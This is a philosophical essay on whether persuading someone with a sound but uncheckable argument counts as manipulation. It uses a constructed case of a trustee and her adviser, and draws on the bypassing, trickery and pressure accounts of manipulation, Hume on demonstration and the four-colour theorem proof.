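# Arguments a person cannot check, and whether persuading with them bypasses reason

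## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion, which works by force or threat, and from rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons. According to the popular bypassing account, manipulation goes around a person's reason, while honest persuasion appeals to it. This fits the easy cases well. A hypnotist goes around his subject's reason, and a friend who points out that the last train leaves at eleven does not. The account is harder to apply when an argument is correct but the person hearing it cannot judge whether it is. Patients and jurors are often in that position, and so is anyone who takes advice from somebody much better informed.

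In a constructed example, Mara is the trustee of a family trust that owns farmland. An adviser gives her a written argument for selling the land, with 200 numbered steps that draw on tax law, soil chemistry and the mathematics of discounting future rents. The argument is good, because every premise is true and every inference holds. Mara reads all of it, and each step looks right to her. But she knows little about any of the three subjects, and if the adviser had made a mistake at step 140, that step would have looked right to her too. She therefore cannot tell whether the argument is good, but it convinces her and she sells the land.

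Did the argument engage Mara's reason or bypass it, and did the adviser manipulate her? He told her nothing false, hid no step and gave her as much time as she wanted. But her conviction doesn't seem to depend much on the quality of the argument, since a subtly bad one would have convinced her just as well. The example deliberately leaves the adviser's motives open. He may have checked every line for her sake, or he may want a commission and not care much whether the argument is sound.

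### Valid, sound and checkable

Logic gives "good argument" a more exact meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. For example, from the premises that every toaster is made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, it follows that every toaster is a time-travel device. This argument is valid, but it is unsound because its premises are false.

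The adviser's argument is sound in this sense. The example is slightly artificial, because the definitions apply only to deductive arguments, whose conclusions are supposed to follow with certainty, and most real financial advice at best makes its conclusion likely. But a deductive example is useful here because, if something is wrong with the way the adviser influenced Mara, the fault can't be in the argument.

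Testing an argument for soundness takes two checks, one of its form and one of its premises. Most logicians hold that validity depends on form alone, so a student of logic could confirm that the adviser's 200 steps follow from one another without knowing anything about soil. She would then know that the conclusion is true if the premises are, but not whether the argument is sound. *Validity and Soundness*, a chapter of an open logic textbook from Open Education Alberta, gives the example of a premise about whether protozoa are animals. One has to consult biology to learn whether it is true. To check the adviser's premises, Mara would have to consult soil chemistry and tax law, which she doesn't know.

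Checking that each statement is true is not enough either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which every statement is true and the argument still fails: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, therefore John Paul II is a pope. If a Swiss Guard who lives there replaces John Paul II, the same form leads from true premises to a false conclusion. For Mara, "each step looks right" could mean that each statement looks true or that each inference looks correct, and she needs to be right about both.

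She also cannot judge the argument by how the sale turns out. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so a good outcome does not show that the adviser's reasoning was sound.

An argument is uncheckable for a particular listener when she cannot assess its soundness with the time, knowledge and ability she has. Another listener may be able to check the same argument. An agronomist who had trained in tax might be able to check the document on Mara's desk in an afternoon.

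### Three families of accounts

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three rough groups. Bypassing accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, or at least her conscious deliberation. The usual example is subliminal advertising, though it is less effective in practice than is popularly believed. On trickery accounts, the manipulator leads someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or into acting on a bad reason, as Iago does when he makes Othello suspicious with lies. Pressure accounts cover tactics such as nagging and emotional blackmail, which make refusal unpleasant but fall short of coercion. Most writers who discuss pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation, and some philosophers define manipulation as either pressure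 or trickery. A minority doubt that any definition will cover all the cases.

Each family of accounts gives a different answer in Mara's case. On a pressure account, the adviser does nothing wrong, because he applies no pressure. On a trickery account, a theorist could object if he encouraged Mara to think she had checked the argument. She may have come away with that faulty belief even though it is not in the document, and even though the premises he gave her and the conclusion are true. On a bypassing account, the answer depends on what "bypassing" means, and the word has several readings that give different results.

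All three families are accounts of what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the identification question and separates it from the evaluation question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Its example is an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. This seems to be manipulation, and it also seems justified. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, even when other considerations outweigh that reason. Others hold that there is only a presumption against manipulation, and that in some situations the presumption no longer holds, so there is no moral reason against it that needs to be outweighed.

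Mitchell and Douglas (2024) also argue, in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, that even rational persuasion can be *pro tanto* wrong, for instance when the persuader has no business giving advice on the matter. So the adviser may have wronged Mara even if he did not manipulate her, and showing that he did manipulate her would not settle whether he should have kept quiet.

### Whether Mara recognises the reasons

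To say whether someone bypassed Mara's reason, one needs some idea of what her reason consists in. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives a characterisation that he intends to be uncontroversial. A person's rational capacities are the ones that let her assess and revise her beliefs by the basic rules of logic, weigh what to believe and do against her own beliefs, values and preferences, adjust these when she gets new information, and act on her judgement of what she has most reason to do. (Gorin sets this out in order to attack the view that manipulation must bypass or subvert these capacities. He thinks that people can use even sound arguments manipulatively.)

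Mara seems to have used all of her rational capacities. She looked for contradictions, weighed the proposal against her duty to the beneficiaries, changed her mind, and acted on the result. If bypassing those capacities means leaving them unused, the adviser did not bypass them.

The philosopher Alan Millar has a stricter view of using a capacity, which Carter discusses in a paper on what it takes to exercise an ability. On Millar's thesis, nobody exercises an ability without succeeding, so someone who draws with Kasparov fifty times has not exercised an ability to beat him. If one of the relevant abilities is telling a sound argument from an unsound one, then on this thesis Mara tried to exercise it on the adviser's document and did not manage to. Whether the argument "engaged" her reason therefore depends partly on whether trying is enough.

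The same uncertainty turns up in the definition of rational persuasion. Mitchell and Douglas say that one person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, if four conditions hold:

1. The persuader brings it about that the other person adopts the attitude.
2. The persuader does this only by giving her reasons for adopting it.
3. She adopts it because she recognises those reasons, or some of them.
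4. The persuader intends all of this.

A reason here is a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude, so a falsehood never qualifies, however convincing. Mitchell and Douglas also require the persuader to state the reason explicitly. Threats and bribes do not count as giving reasons in this sense, but they do in another sense because they work by creating a new practical reason.

The adviser meets the first two conditions. He brought about Mara's decision, and he did it only by stating facts that together count in favour of selling. Suppose he also intended it to happen in this way. The remaining question is whether the case meets the third condition, which depends on what "recognises" means.

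Mitchell and Douglas include the condition to rule out a certain kind of accident. Suppose you call someone and urge her to replace her phone because it is insecure. She does not care about security, but during the call she notices how bad the sound is and decides to buy a new phone for that reason. Giving her reasons caused the change, but she did not act on the reasons you gave. Mara would be in the same position if the document's sheer length had persuaded her. But she read the steps and moved from one to the next because each seemed to follow, so her case is less obvious than the phone example.

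On an undemanding reading, Mara recognises a reason if she believes the relevant fact and that fact does support selling. The paper *What Apparent Reasons Appear to Be* describes a popular family of views along these lines. These views don't require a person to think of the fact as a reason, which makes them attractive because they don't demand too much intellectual sophistication from ordinary rational people. Mara easily meets this standard, since she believes what step 87 states and it is part of the case for selling.

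Dietz (2022) argues that recognising something entails knowing it, which supports the opposite conclusion. Mara can recognise that the soil is turning saline only if it is and she knows that it is. But she would have accepted a wrong figure for salinity as readily as the right one. On many views of knowledge, that means she did not come to know the figure by reading it and finding it plausible. She might still know it on the adviser's word. Mitchell and Douglas allow that an expert's word can itself be a reason, as when a meteorologist declares that it will rain tomorrow. But then Mara would be relying on the adviser's word, which she could have done without reading 200 steps.

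*What Apparent Reasons Appear to Be* defends a position in between. On this view, something is an apparent reason for a person if it appears to her to be a fact and she is *competently* attracted to treating it as a reason. Mara is certainly attracted to treating the steps as reasons, but it is much less clear that her attraction is competent, at least once the document gets into soil chemistry.

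The words "or some of them" further complicate the third condition. Suppose one premise is that rents have fallen for five years running. Mara can confirm that from the trust's own accounts, so she recognises at least one of the adviser's reasons on any reading of "recognise". If that were enough, almost anybody who understood a page of a long argument would count as rationally persuaded by the whole of it. In a chain of 200 steps, the one step a listener can check may hardly support the conclusion without the others. It seems more sensible to require that the reasons she recognises be enough to lead her to the conclusion. Mara falls well short of that standard, unless recognising a reason takes very little.

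Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, in effect takes the undemanding reading. Marin gives the example of someone with no medical training who looks online for a healthier diet and finds two camps that disagree about which blood marker matters. Both can cite studies. She cannot judge the strength of either case, so something minor, such as which camp reached her first, decides which one persuades her. Marin accepts that this counts as rational persuasion on Mitchell and Douglas's definition, and takes the example to show that persuasion can meet the definition while giving the person persuaded little protection.

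Both readings have awkward consequences. If recognising a reason requires only that it seem to be one, then Mara was rationally persuaded, but so was the dieter who would have reached the opposite conclusion had she clicked on a different link. If it requires knowledge, Mara fails the third condition, and so do many patients and students whose doctors and teachers explain things to them in good faith. Failing it would not show that somebody had manipulated her. Mitchell and Douglas find it plausible that their four conditions are necessary for rational persuasion, but they claim only that the conditions are jointly sufficient, so the definition does not settle a case that misses one of them.

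### What the arguer does and what happens in the listener

Part of the difficulty is that the second and fourth conditions are about the adviser, while the third is about Mara. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, recommends separating the kind of persuasion someone attempts from the rationality of the resulting change of mind. McKenna's example is a video that shows the horrors of factory farming with almost no narration. Its makers do not state their reasons explicitly, so by Mitchell and Douglas's standard they are not giving reasons. Yet a viewer who comes to think that factory farming is wrong may respond just as rationally as someone who read the same case set out in premises and a conclusion. In Mara's case, by contrast, the adviser stated every reason in full, and the doubt is about how Mara responded to them.

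Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguishes arguments from inferences, though for other purposes. The word "argument" can mean a set of propositions, some of them premises and one of them the conclusion. An inference is a psychological transition from one belief to another, and it can be unjustified. Soundness is a property of the propositions in the adviser's document, so a sound argument there does not guarantee that the inference Mara makes when she reads it is justified.

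Suppose the trust has a second trustee, the agronomist with training in tax, and the adviser sends her and Mara the same document and covering letter. The agronomist checks the document, finds it sound and agrees to sell. This is a clear case of rational persuasion. The adviser did the same thing to Mara, but her thinking was different because she could not check the document. If he manipulated Mara but not the agronomist, the explanation must be either that difference in their thinking or something about him, such as his knowing that only the agronomist could catch a mistake.

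We can also keep Mara the same and change the adviser. In one version he spent a month verifying the argument for her, and in another he bought it from a colleague and never read past the first page. Mara reads the same 200 steps in both versions, with the same understanding and the same blind spots, so she reasons the same way in both. Many people would still say that only the second adviser might have manipulated her.

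## What makes an argument impossible for a person to check

Mara could not tell the adviser's document from one with a subtle mistake, and at least four things could be responsible. The document may be too long for her to check without making a mistake. It may depend on premises she cannot verify, or on concepts she doesn't have. It may also omit facts that would change her decision. These problems often occur together, but more time, more training and better tools help with some and do very little for others.

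### Length

Suppose Mara understands every term, can look up every premise, and judges each step correctly with a probability of 0.995, or one mistake in 200 steps on average. If her mistakes are independent, the probability that she judges all 200 steps correctly is 0.995^200, or about 0.37, so she will probably make at least one mistake. To have a 95 per cent chance of judging every step correctly, she would have to keep her error rate down to about one step in 3,900. Even very careful readers have the same problem when an argument is long enough. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that, with an error rate of one in a thousand, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely to have failed than not.

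The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real mistakes tend to cluster. If Mara misunderstands discounting, she will probably misjudge many of the steps that use it and still get the tax law right. Without independence, we can infer almost nothing about the whole document from the figure of 0.995. With that same average, she might get everything right 995 times in a thousand and everything wrong the other five times, or she might make exactly one mistake on every reading, at an unpredictable step, and never get through the document correctly. Assuming independence also makes rereading look more useful than it is. A second reading will catch many random slips, but Mara will still misunderstand discounting.

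"Judging a step correctly" also combines accepting good steps with rejecting bad ones. If a document has 200 steps and one is bad, a reader who accepts every step judges 199 correctly, a success rate of 0.995, even though he has no ability to detect mistakes. For Mara, the important number is the share of bad steps she would notice, which may be close to zero in soil chemistry.

Accuracy on single steps may not carry over to long arguments either. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes language models that write a step in a long proof, then reject it as a trivial error when shown it alone. According to the paper, a competent human would not make such elementary mistakes, so the effect may be weaker in people.

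A theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong, as Gwern points out in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, so none of these figures is the probability that the conclusion is true.

A long argument can give someone reason to doubt its conclusion even if they have made no mistakes. In *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, Schechter describes a thinker who starts with one justified belief and reaches a conclusion through a very long series of simple, competent inferences. He argues that this thinker should suspect a mistake somewhere and so should not believe the conclusion. The doubt comes only from the thinker's own fallibility, because Schechter uses a single premise to rule out the more familiar explanation that small doubts about many premises add up. That happens in a raffle with a thousand tickets, where one can reasonably believe of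 each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will. One objection Schechter considers is that the thinker's self-doubt undermines his belief that he is justified, but not his justification for the conclusion.

If length were Mara's only difficulty, she could probably overcome it with time, tools and training. She could read ten steps a day, or ask a second person to go over the document. If somebody wrote it out in a formal language, a program could check the inferences. Training would lower her error rate.

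### Hume on demonstration

The worry about long arguments goes back at least to *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume says that the rules of mathematics are certain, but the people who apply them can make mistakes. We therefore have to correct each piece of reasoning by a second judgement about how often our reasoning has gone wrong before, and in this way "all knowledge degenerates into probability". A mathematician becomes more confident in a new proof each time he runs over it, more confident again when his friends approve, and most confident when the learned world does. Hume adds that merchants don't rely on the certainty of numbers in long accounts, but arrange the accounts in a way that gives them more security than the accountant's skill alone would.

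Hume argues that even short sums are not certain. A long addition consists of many additions of two single numbers. If each of these were certain, the total would be certain too, and nobody thinks it is. Small chances of error compound over many steps, so Hume reasons back from the unreliable total to a slight unreliability in every step.

Hume then argues that our judgement of our own reliability is also fallible, so we need a third judgement to correct the second, a fourth to correct the third, and so on without end. Each correction weakens the original belief a little, and he claims that infinitely many corrections would destroy it entirely.

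Most philosophers have thought this regress a bad argument. *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a modern article on the section, quotes David Stove's verdict that it is "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". One fault is that infinitely many reductions need not add up to a total loss of confidence. If the first correction lowers Mara's confidence by one percentage point and each later correction lowers it by half as much as the one before, she never loses more than two points. It is also unclear why doubt about an estimate should always lower it. If Mara thinks she catches nine mistakes in ten but may have misjudged herself, the true figure could be higher.

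Hume's own answer is psychological. He says nobody has ever sincerely doubted everything, because nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe. After the first correction or two, the mind is so strained that further corrections hardly affect what we believe. He adds that subtle reasoning convinces us less the more effort it takes to follow. If so, a 200-step argument should do little to convince most readers, and when one convinces somebody like Mara, we can reasonably ask how much the steps contributed.

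In *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, De Pierris argues that commentators have concentrated on the regress and neglected the more interesting argument about demonstration that comes before it. The earlier argument is also the one that applies to Mara. The length of the document can matter even if her confidence doesn't fall to zero.

Viteri and DeDeo have another reply to the worry that mistakes compound along a chain. Most proofs come back to the same claims from several directions and so form a network. If the adviser had given Mara two separate 100-step arguments for selling, she would have needed only one of them to hold. With an error rate of 0.005 per step and independent mistakes, the chance of a mistake in both arguments is about 16 per cent, compared with about 63 per cent for a mistake in a single 200-step chain. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*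 (2020) reaches a similar result in a probabilistic model of mathematics, where each further line of proof makes a claim more likely to be true.

To see whether real proofs have this structure, Viteri and DeDeo analysed 48 machine-aided proofs and four human-written works, including Euclid's geometry and Spinoza's *Ethics*. They then modelled how confident a reasoner would become. In their model, a plausible conclusion also makes the claims that support it more credible. The network for the four-colour theorem has more than 12,000 claims, yet modelled confidence in the theorem still averages 0.989 with one mistake in every hundred steps.

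This doesn't help Mara much. The effect cannot occur in a simple chain, and the adviser's document is a simple chain if each step depends on the one before. The model describes how confidence forms, and Viteri and DeDeo note that it can represent false beliefs as well as true ones. They mention proofs about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes shapes, in which gaps went unnoticed for a long time because steps seemed intuitively true.

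### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a convincing but flawed proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for over a decade (Quanta Magazine, 2023). They had the time and training to check it but missed the flaw. The proof's length was hardly the obstacle, since Kempe thought he had to deal with only four cases.

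Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem in 1976 by reducing it to calculations on 1,834 configurations and having a computer program check each one (Cook 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*). The work took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's recollection that at an early talk about the result, people over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

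The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof changed what counts as mathematical knowledge. In Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, he begins with three traditional features of a proof: it convinces people, a person can survey it, and someone could write it out in a formal language. Nobody can survey the computer proof, because going through its calculations would take more than a lifetime. Mathematicians instead trust a machine, and their confidence in it depends on empirical facts about it. Tymoczko concluded that we know the theorem *a posteriori*, or partly from experience, and that mathematics now includes something like experiments.

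Many philosophers disagreed with Tymoczko. Paul Teller replied that he had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's complicated proof doesn't become a different kind of proof just because I cannot follow it. In the same way, the adviser's argument is no less sound because Mara cannot check it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has empirical aspects, but thought this was equally true of calculation by hand. Edward Swart, in the MAA's summary of his 1980 article, held that all mathematical truths are *a priori*, or knowable by reason alone, however people arrive at them. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the knowledge is *a posteriori*, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a human's.

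Tyler Burge's work suggests a different reply, which also applies to Mara. In a long deduction, a thinker relies on memory for the earlier steps instead of proving them again each time she uses them. In *Content Preservation*, Burge (1993) grants that long deductions are more prone to error than simple intuitions, and he sets certainty aside, but he still counts the resulting knowledge as *a priori*. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge thinks memory in such cases only preserves a claim and adds nothing to its justification. Burge compares this with the way we take in what other people tell us.

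Burge calls the right to rely on such a source "entitlement". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* contrasts this with justification, which, unlike entitlement, requires a person to be able to cite good reasons for her belief. Burge later argued that we are entitled to accept the output of Appel and Haken's program unless we have a particular reason to doubt it.

If he is right, Mara may be entitled to believe that she should sell the land even though she cannot check the argument. But this entitlement would not give her any way to notice a mistake at step 140. It also holds only if she has no reason for doubt, and the adviser's commission might be such a reason.

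The dispute also showed that surveying a proof can mean two different things. Secco and Pereira borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the ability to verify each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps together are enough. A one-page outline could show Mara how the tax, soil and rent sections combine into a case for selling, but it wouldn't enable her to verify any of them.

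### Premises, concepts and omissions

Even a short argument can have a premise that the listener cannot verify. Suppose one line of the document gives the salt content of the lower field. Mara knows what the figure means, so to check it she needs a laboratory test, not more training. Other premises cannot be checked at all, such as a claim about what a tenant, now dead, once told the adviser on the telephone. Mathematicians have a similar problem. Paulson (2023) observes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that doing mathematics today means trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work.

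Mara may not notice when she lacks a concept. Suppose the adviser had mistakenly argued that the lower field drains badly because it is saline and sodic soils drain badly. Mara would have accepted this, because she thinks "saline" and "sodic" both just mean salty. A soil scientist would have objected that saline soil contains a lot of dissolved salt, while sodic soil has a high proportion of sodium attached to its clay, and a field can be one without the other. Rereading won't help Mara, and a dictionary will help only if she suspects she needs one. She needs training, which could take years.

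Experts can also be unable to check an argument. When the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki released a claimed proof of a famous conjecture about numbers, his methods were so far from the mainstream that other specialists, Cook reports, were still trying to understand it four years later. One of them could follow many of the arguments to some extent but not the overall strategy, which is the reverse of Mara's position with her one-page outline. The arguer may not be able to help much, either. In Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word*, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg says that people who know an idea very well find it hard to imagine never having seen it.

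Omissions are more puzzling, because a missing fact can't make a sound deductive argument unsound. Suppose the council is planning a railway station next to the farm that would triple the value of the land, and Mara hasn't heard about it. If the argument concludes only that next year's rent won't cover the trust's costs, the station makes no difference. But if it concludes that Mara ought to sell now, it needs a premise that no other consideration outweighs the ones given, and the station may well make that premise false. To check this argument, Mara has to check a claim about everything the adviser left out, whether deliberately or because he didn't know it.

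Extra time helps her find what the argument leaves out only if she has some idea where to look. Experience is more useful, since a land agent would routinely ask about planning applications. But neither time nor experience can assure her that nothing is missing. A search tool can't either, because she has to think of the question before she can search for the answer.

### Finding an argument and checking it

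An argument can be far harder to find than to check, so the adviser's much greater knowledge is not enough to make his argument uncheckable for Mara. For example, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not a prime number. A person working by hand could spend a lifetime looking for a factor, because they would have to try more than ten million primes before reaching one that works. But the number is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287, and anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm this in an afternoon, whether the factors came from a genius, a computer or a known liar.

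Multiplying the two factors does not show that they are prime, and that claim is harder to check. A single example can show that something exists, but not that nothing of a certain kind exists. One map that needed five colours would have refuted the four-colour theorem, but Appel and Haken needed a computer to prove that there is no such map.

A person can also be unable to check an argument from someone of equal ability. If two equally competent trustees disagree about what was in a letter, and only one of them read it before it was destroyed, the other cannot check what she says.

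Moral and practical arguments are seldom easier to check than to find. Whether Mara ought to sell depends on how selling compares with everything else she could do with the land, such as leasing it to a different farmer or waiting five years. The adviser cannot give her anything that settles this question the way the two factors settle the arithmetic one. Several premises are about future rents and prices, which nobody can verify yet. She also has to weigh a safer income against the family's attachment to the farm, and there is no agreed procedure for doing that, as there is for multiplying two numbers.

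Sometimes an argument that takes a long time to find is quick to check. If the adviser spends a week finding an insurer who offers the trust identical cover for half the price, Mara can confirm it by comparing two policies. Counterexamples in ethics are somewhat similar. A philosopher may need months to think of a case in which a moral principle has an absurd result, and someone who accepts the principle may see the problem within a minute. She can confirm that the principle conflicts with her judgement about the case, but she still has to weigh whether to give up the principle or the judgement.

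### Degrees, persons and times

Uncheckability is a matter of degree. Mara can already confirm the past rents from the trust's accounts, and she could pay for a soil test, but she cannot yet follow the discounting. The probability that she would notice if the argument were unsound is a better measure of how checkable the document is for her than the number of steps she can verify, because in a chain a single bad step that she can't verify is enough to ruin the argument. That probability is low for Mara, but it may be high for the agronomist with training in tax.

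The probability also depends on the kind of flaw. Mara would probably notice a wrong figure for last year's rent but would probably miss a confusion between saline and sodic soil. She is therefore safer from accidental mistakes, some of which she will be able to spot, than from someone who knows what she doesn't understand and puts the flaw there.

Whether a person can check an argument also changes over time. Mara could take a course in soil science, or hire someone who has. She could also become less able to check the argument if the accounts are destroyed or she forgets how the early steps went. In the original example, the adviser gave Mara as much time as she wanted. If he had told her that the buyer needed an answer that evening, she would have been unable to check even the parts of the document that she could have checked in a month.

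## What "bypassing reason" can mean

Philosophers have used "bypassing" to mean quite different things. Some mean influence that works without the listener thinking at all. Others mean that the arguer hides something from the listener, or that he impairs her reasoning as she thinks.

### No reasoning at all

An influence literally bypasses someone's reason if it produces her choice without involving her reasoning. The usual example is subliminal advertising, in which the words "Drink Coke" flash past too quickly for a viewer to notice, and he buys a bottle without having considered it. Gorin mentions two stranger cases. In a story by Harry Frankfurt, a man called Black has equipment that lets him control Jones's brain and so determine what Jones chooses, but he never has to use it because Jones does what Black wants anyway. In a story by Alfred Mele, a dean who wants an academic called Beth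 to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her into having the values of a tireless scholar, and they succeed.

Such stories come from the debate about free will, where "bypassing" has a related use. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr discuss whether people like Beth are morally responsible for what they do. They compare explanations that focus on the manipulator with the main rival explanations, called "bypassing views". But the dean replaces many of Beth's values at once, whereas the adviser only wants Mara to sell a farm.

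The adviser did not bypass Mara's reason in this literal sense, because she would have stopped to ask questions if the rents in the document had not matched the trust's accounts.

As an account of manipulation, though, the literal reading is far too narrow. In Gorin's case *Election*, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he regularly quotes Scripture in public to make himself more attractive to them. If this wins him their votes, he has plausibly manipulated them. Yet his plan relies on the voters' ability to reason, because they have to infer from the quotations that he is like them, and from this that they have a reason to vote for him.

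Everyday manipulation is usually like *Election* in this respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten common tactics, including guilt trips, exaggeration and nagging, and finds that none completely bypasses the target's capacity for deliberation. A broader reading of "bypassing reason" could include appeals to unconscious motives, which the philosopher Eric Cave calls "motive manipulation", but Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation works that way.

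The literal reading is also too broad. Renzo (2021) points out in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* that I can stop you from acting on your reasons by getting you drunk or hitting you on the head, and neither is manipulation. A defender of the literal reading could reply that a blow to the head, unlike brainwashing, doesn't produce a choice. That reply seems fair, but it doesn't help with *Election*.

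### Hidden influence

A more promising idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's conscious attention. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in the way she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to understand what was affecting her. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulating the customers, because he relies on a bias they don't notice. A nutrition label differs because it encourages them to stop and think. Susser and colleagues add that people who discover they have been manipulated feel played, because they realise they didn't understand their own motives at the time.

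Hardly anything about the adviser's document is hidden in the ordinary sense. Mara knows that he wants her to sell and wrote it to convince her, and she has read every sentence. But she doesn't see how it convinces her. She accepts step 140 because it reads smoothly, comes after 139 steps that seemed fine and contradicts nothing she knows, but she thinks she accepts it because she has seen that it follows.

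She could easily discover that she had not really checked the pages on drainage. If a friend asked her to explain the difference between saline and sodic soil, she would realise it within a minute. But she can't tell by looking inward whether a particular step convinced her because it is right or because it looks right, since the two feel the same to her. So the influence is hidden if she has to be able to discover what moved her at each step, but not if she only has to be able to discover the limits of her knowledge.

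The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a slightly different test. He thinks a chain of events manipulates someone if it changes her behaviour and has the desired effect only because she is unaware of the chain. Suppose the adviser had told Mara, just before she signed, that she wouldn't have noticed a mistake in the soil section. If she would have signed anyway because she trusted him, the document's effect didn't depend on her ignorance of how it worked. If she would have stopped to call an agronomist, the effect did depend on that ignorance. Two trustees could therefore read the same document with the same understanding, and only one of them would meet Strudler's condition.

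Susser and colleagues also require the manipulator to target a weakness. Their examples are cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed, and personal circumstances, such as financial desperation. Not knowing soil chemistry doesn't seem to count, although a tendency to mistake easy reading for understanding might. An adviser who wrote 200 steps because the case needed them did not target a weakness, but one who had a clear ten-step version and sent the long one because long documents impress people probably did.

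Openness can even conceal things. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) discusses the political theorist Andrew Sabl's argument that politicians can get away with procedural manoeuvres without keeping them secret. They release huge amounts of information about the procedures, then supply a biased summary that makes sense of it all. Most people are too bewildered to work out what is going on. A definition that asks what a person could *easily* become aware of can cover this case, and it could also cover the adviser with the ten-step version.

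Definitions that require more understanding than this soon cover too much. An early one by the political theorist Alan Ware requires, among other things, that the person doesn't know or doesn't understand how the other affects her choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". It contrasts this with honest and rational arguments that lead people to endorse their new beliefs authentically, but adds that the distinction is contentious in practice. Mara seems to fit both descriptions, because the adviser gave her an honest and rational argument and she endorses the conclusion, but she doesn't fully understand how she came to endorse it. Few people ever fully understand how they came to accept a conclusion. A student who suddenly sees why a proof works, for example,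 usually doesn't know what made her see it.

The usual objection to hidden-influence accounts is that much manipulation is obvious, such as nagging or trying to make someone feel guilty. Susser and colleagues reply that the manipulator in such cases is probably trying to hide his strategy and failing. Strictly speaking, they say, he has succeeded in manipulating someone only if she is unaware of what he is doing. This is plausible for some guilt trips, but less so for a child nagging for ice cream, who isn't trying to hide anything. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, holds instead that manipulation is sometimes hidden and always careless.

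Suppose Mara's adviser writes on the first page that he earns a commission and that she won't be able to check the sections on soil and discounting. He is no longer hiding anything, and she may now read those sections only as his opinion. Disclosure may therefore clear him of manipulation, but if she still finds the steps convincing as she reads them, she is no better than before at telling a good step from a bad one.

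### Hidden intentions

Perhaps a manipulator has to hide only his intentions. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. In *On the concept of political manipulation*, Whitfield (2020) defends the view that manipulation is a single concept with necessary and sufficient conditions. On his definition, a manipulator tries to make someone want, intend or do something other than what he takes her to want or intend, using methods that obscure his intentions towards her and let him deny them. Iago is a natural example, since he could hardly have ruined Othello without pretending to be his friend.

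Hiding an aim affects the other person's reasoning indirectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who doesn't know what you are after may not think about whether to resist you. This is partly right in Mara's case. If she had known about the commission, she would have read more suspiciously, but she still would not have known any soil chemistry. She might have hired somebody who did. The adviser's silence would therefore matter because it kept her from looking for help.

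On this account, an adviser who was working for Mara, as he appeared to be, did not manipulate her, but one who pretended to be disinterested may have. But an adviser can hide his intentions without bypassing someone's reason. It would be odd to say that his secret commission bypassed the reason of the second trustee, the agronomist who could check the whole document.

Nagging is a problem here too, because a teenager who nags for a new phone has no hidden intention. Whitfield sometimes requires only plausible deniability, but Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible. He also observes that people generally hide their intention to do anything others will object to, including stealing a car, so the hiding doesn't explain what is objectionable about the act.

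### Non-rational influences

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers one way to develop this idea, on which the manipulator lets the victim deliberate but introduces something non-rational, such as fear or flattery, and so bypasses *rational* deliberation even if he doesn't bypass deliberation altogether.

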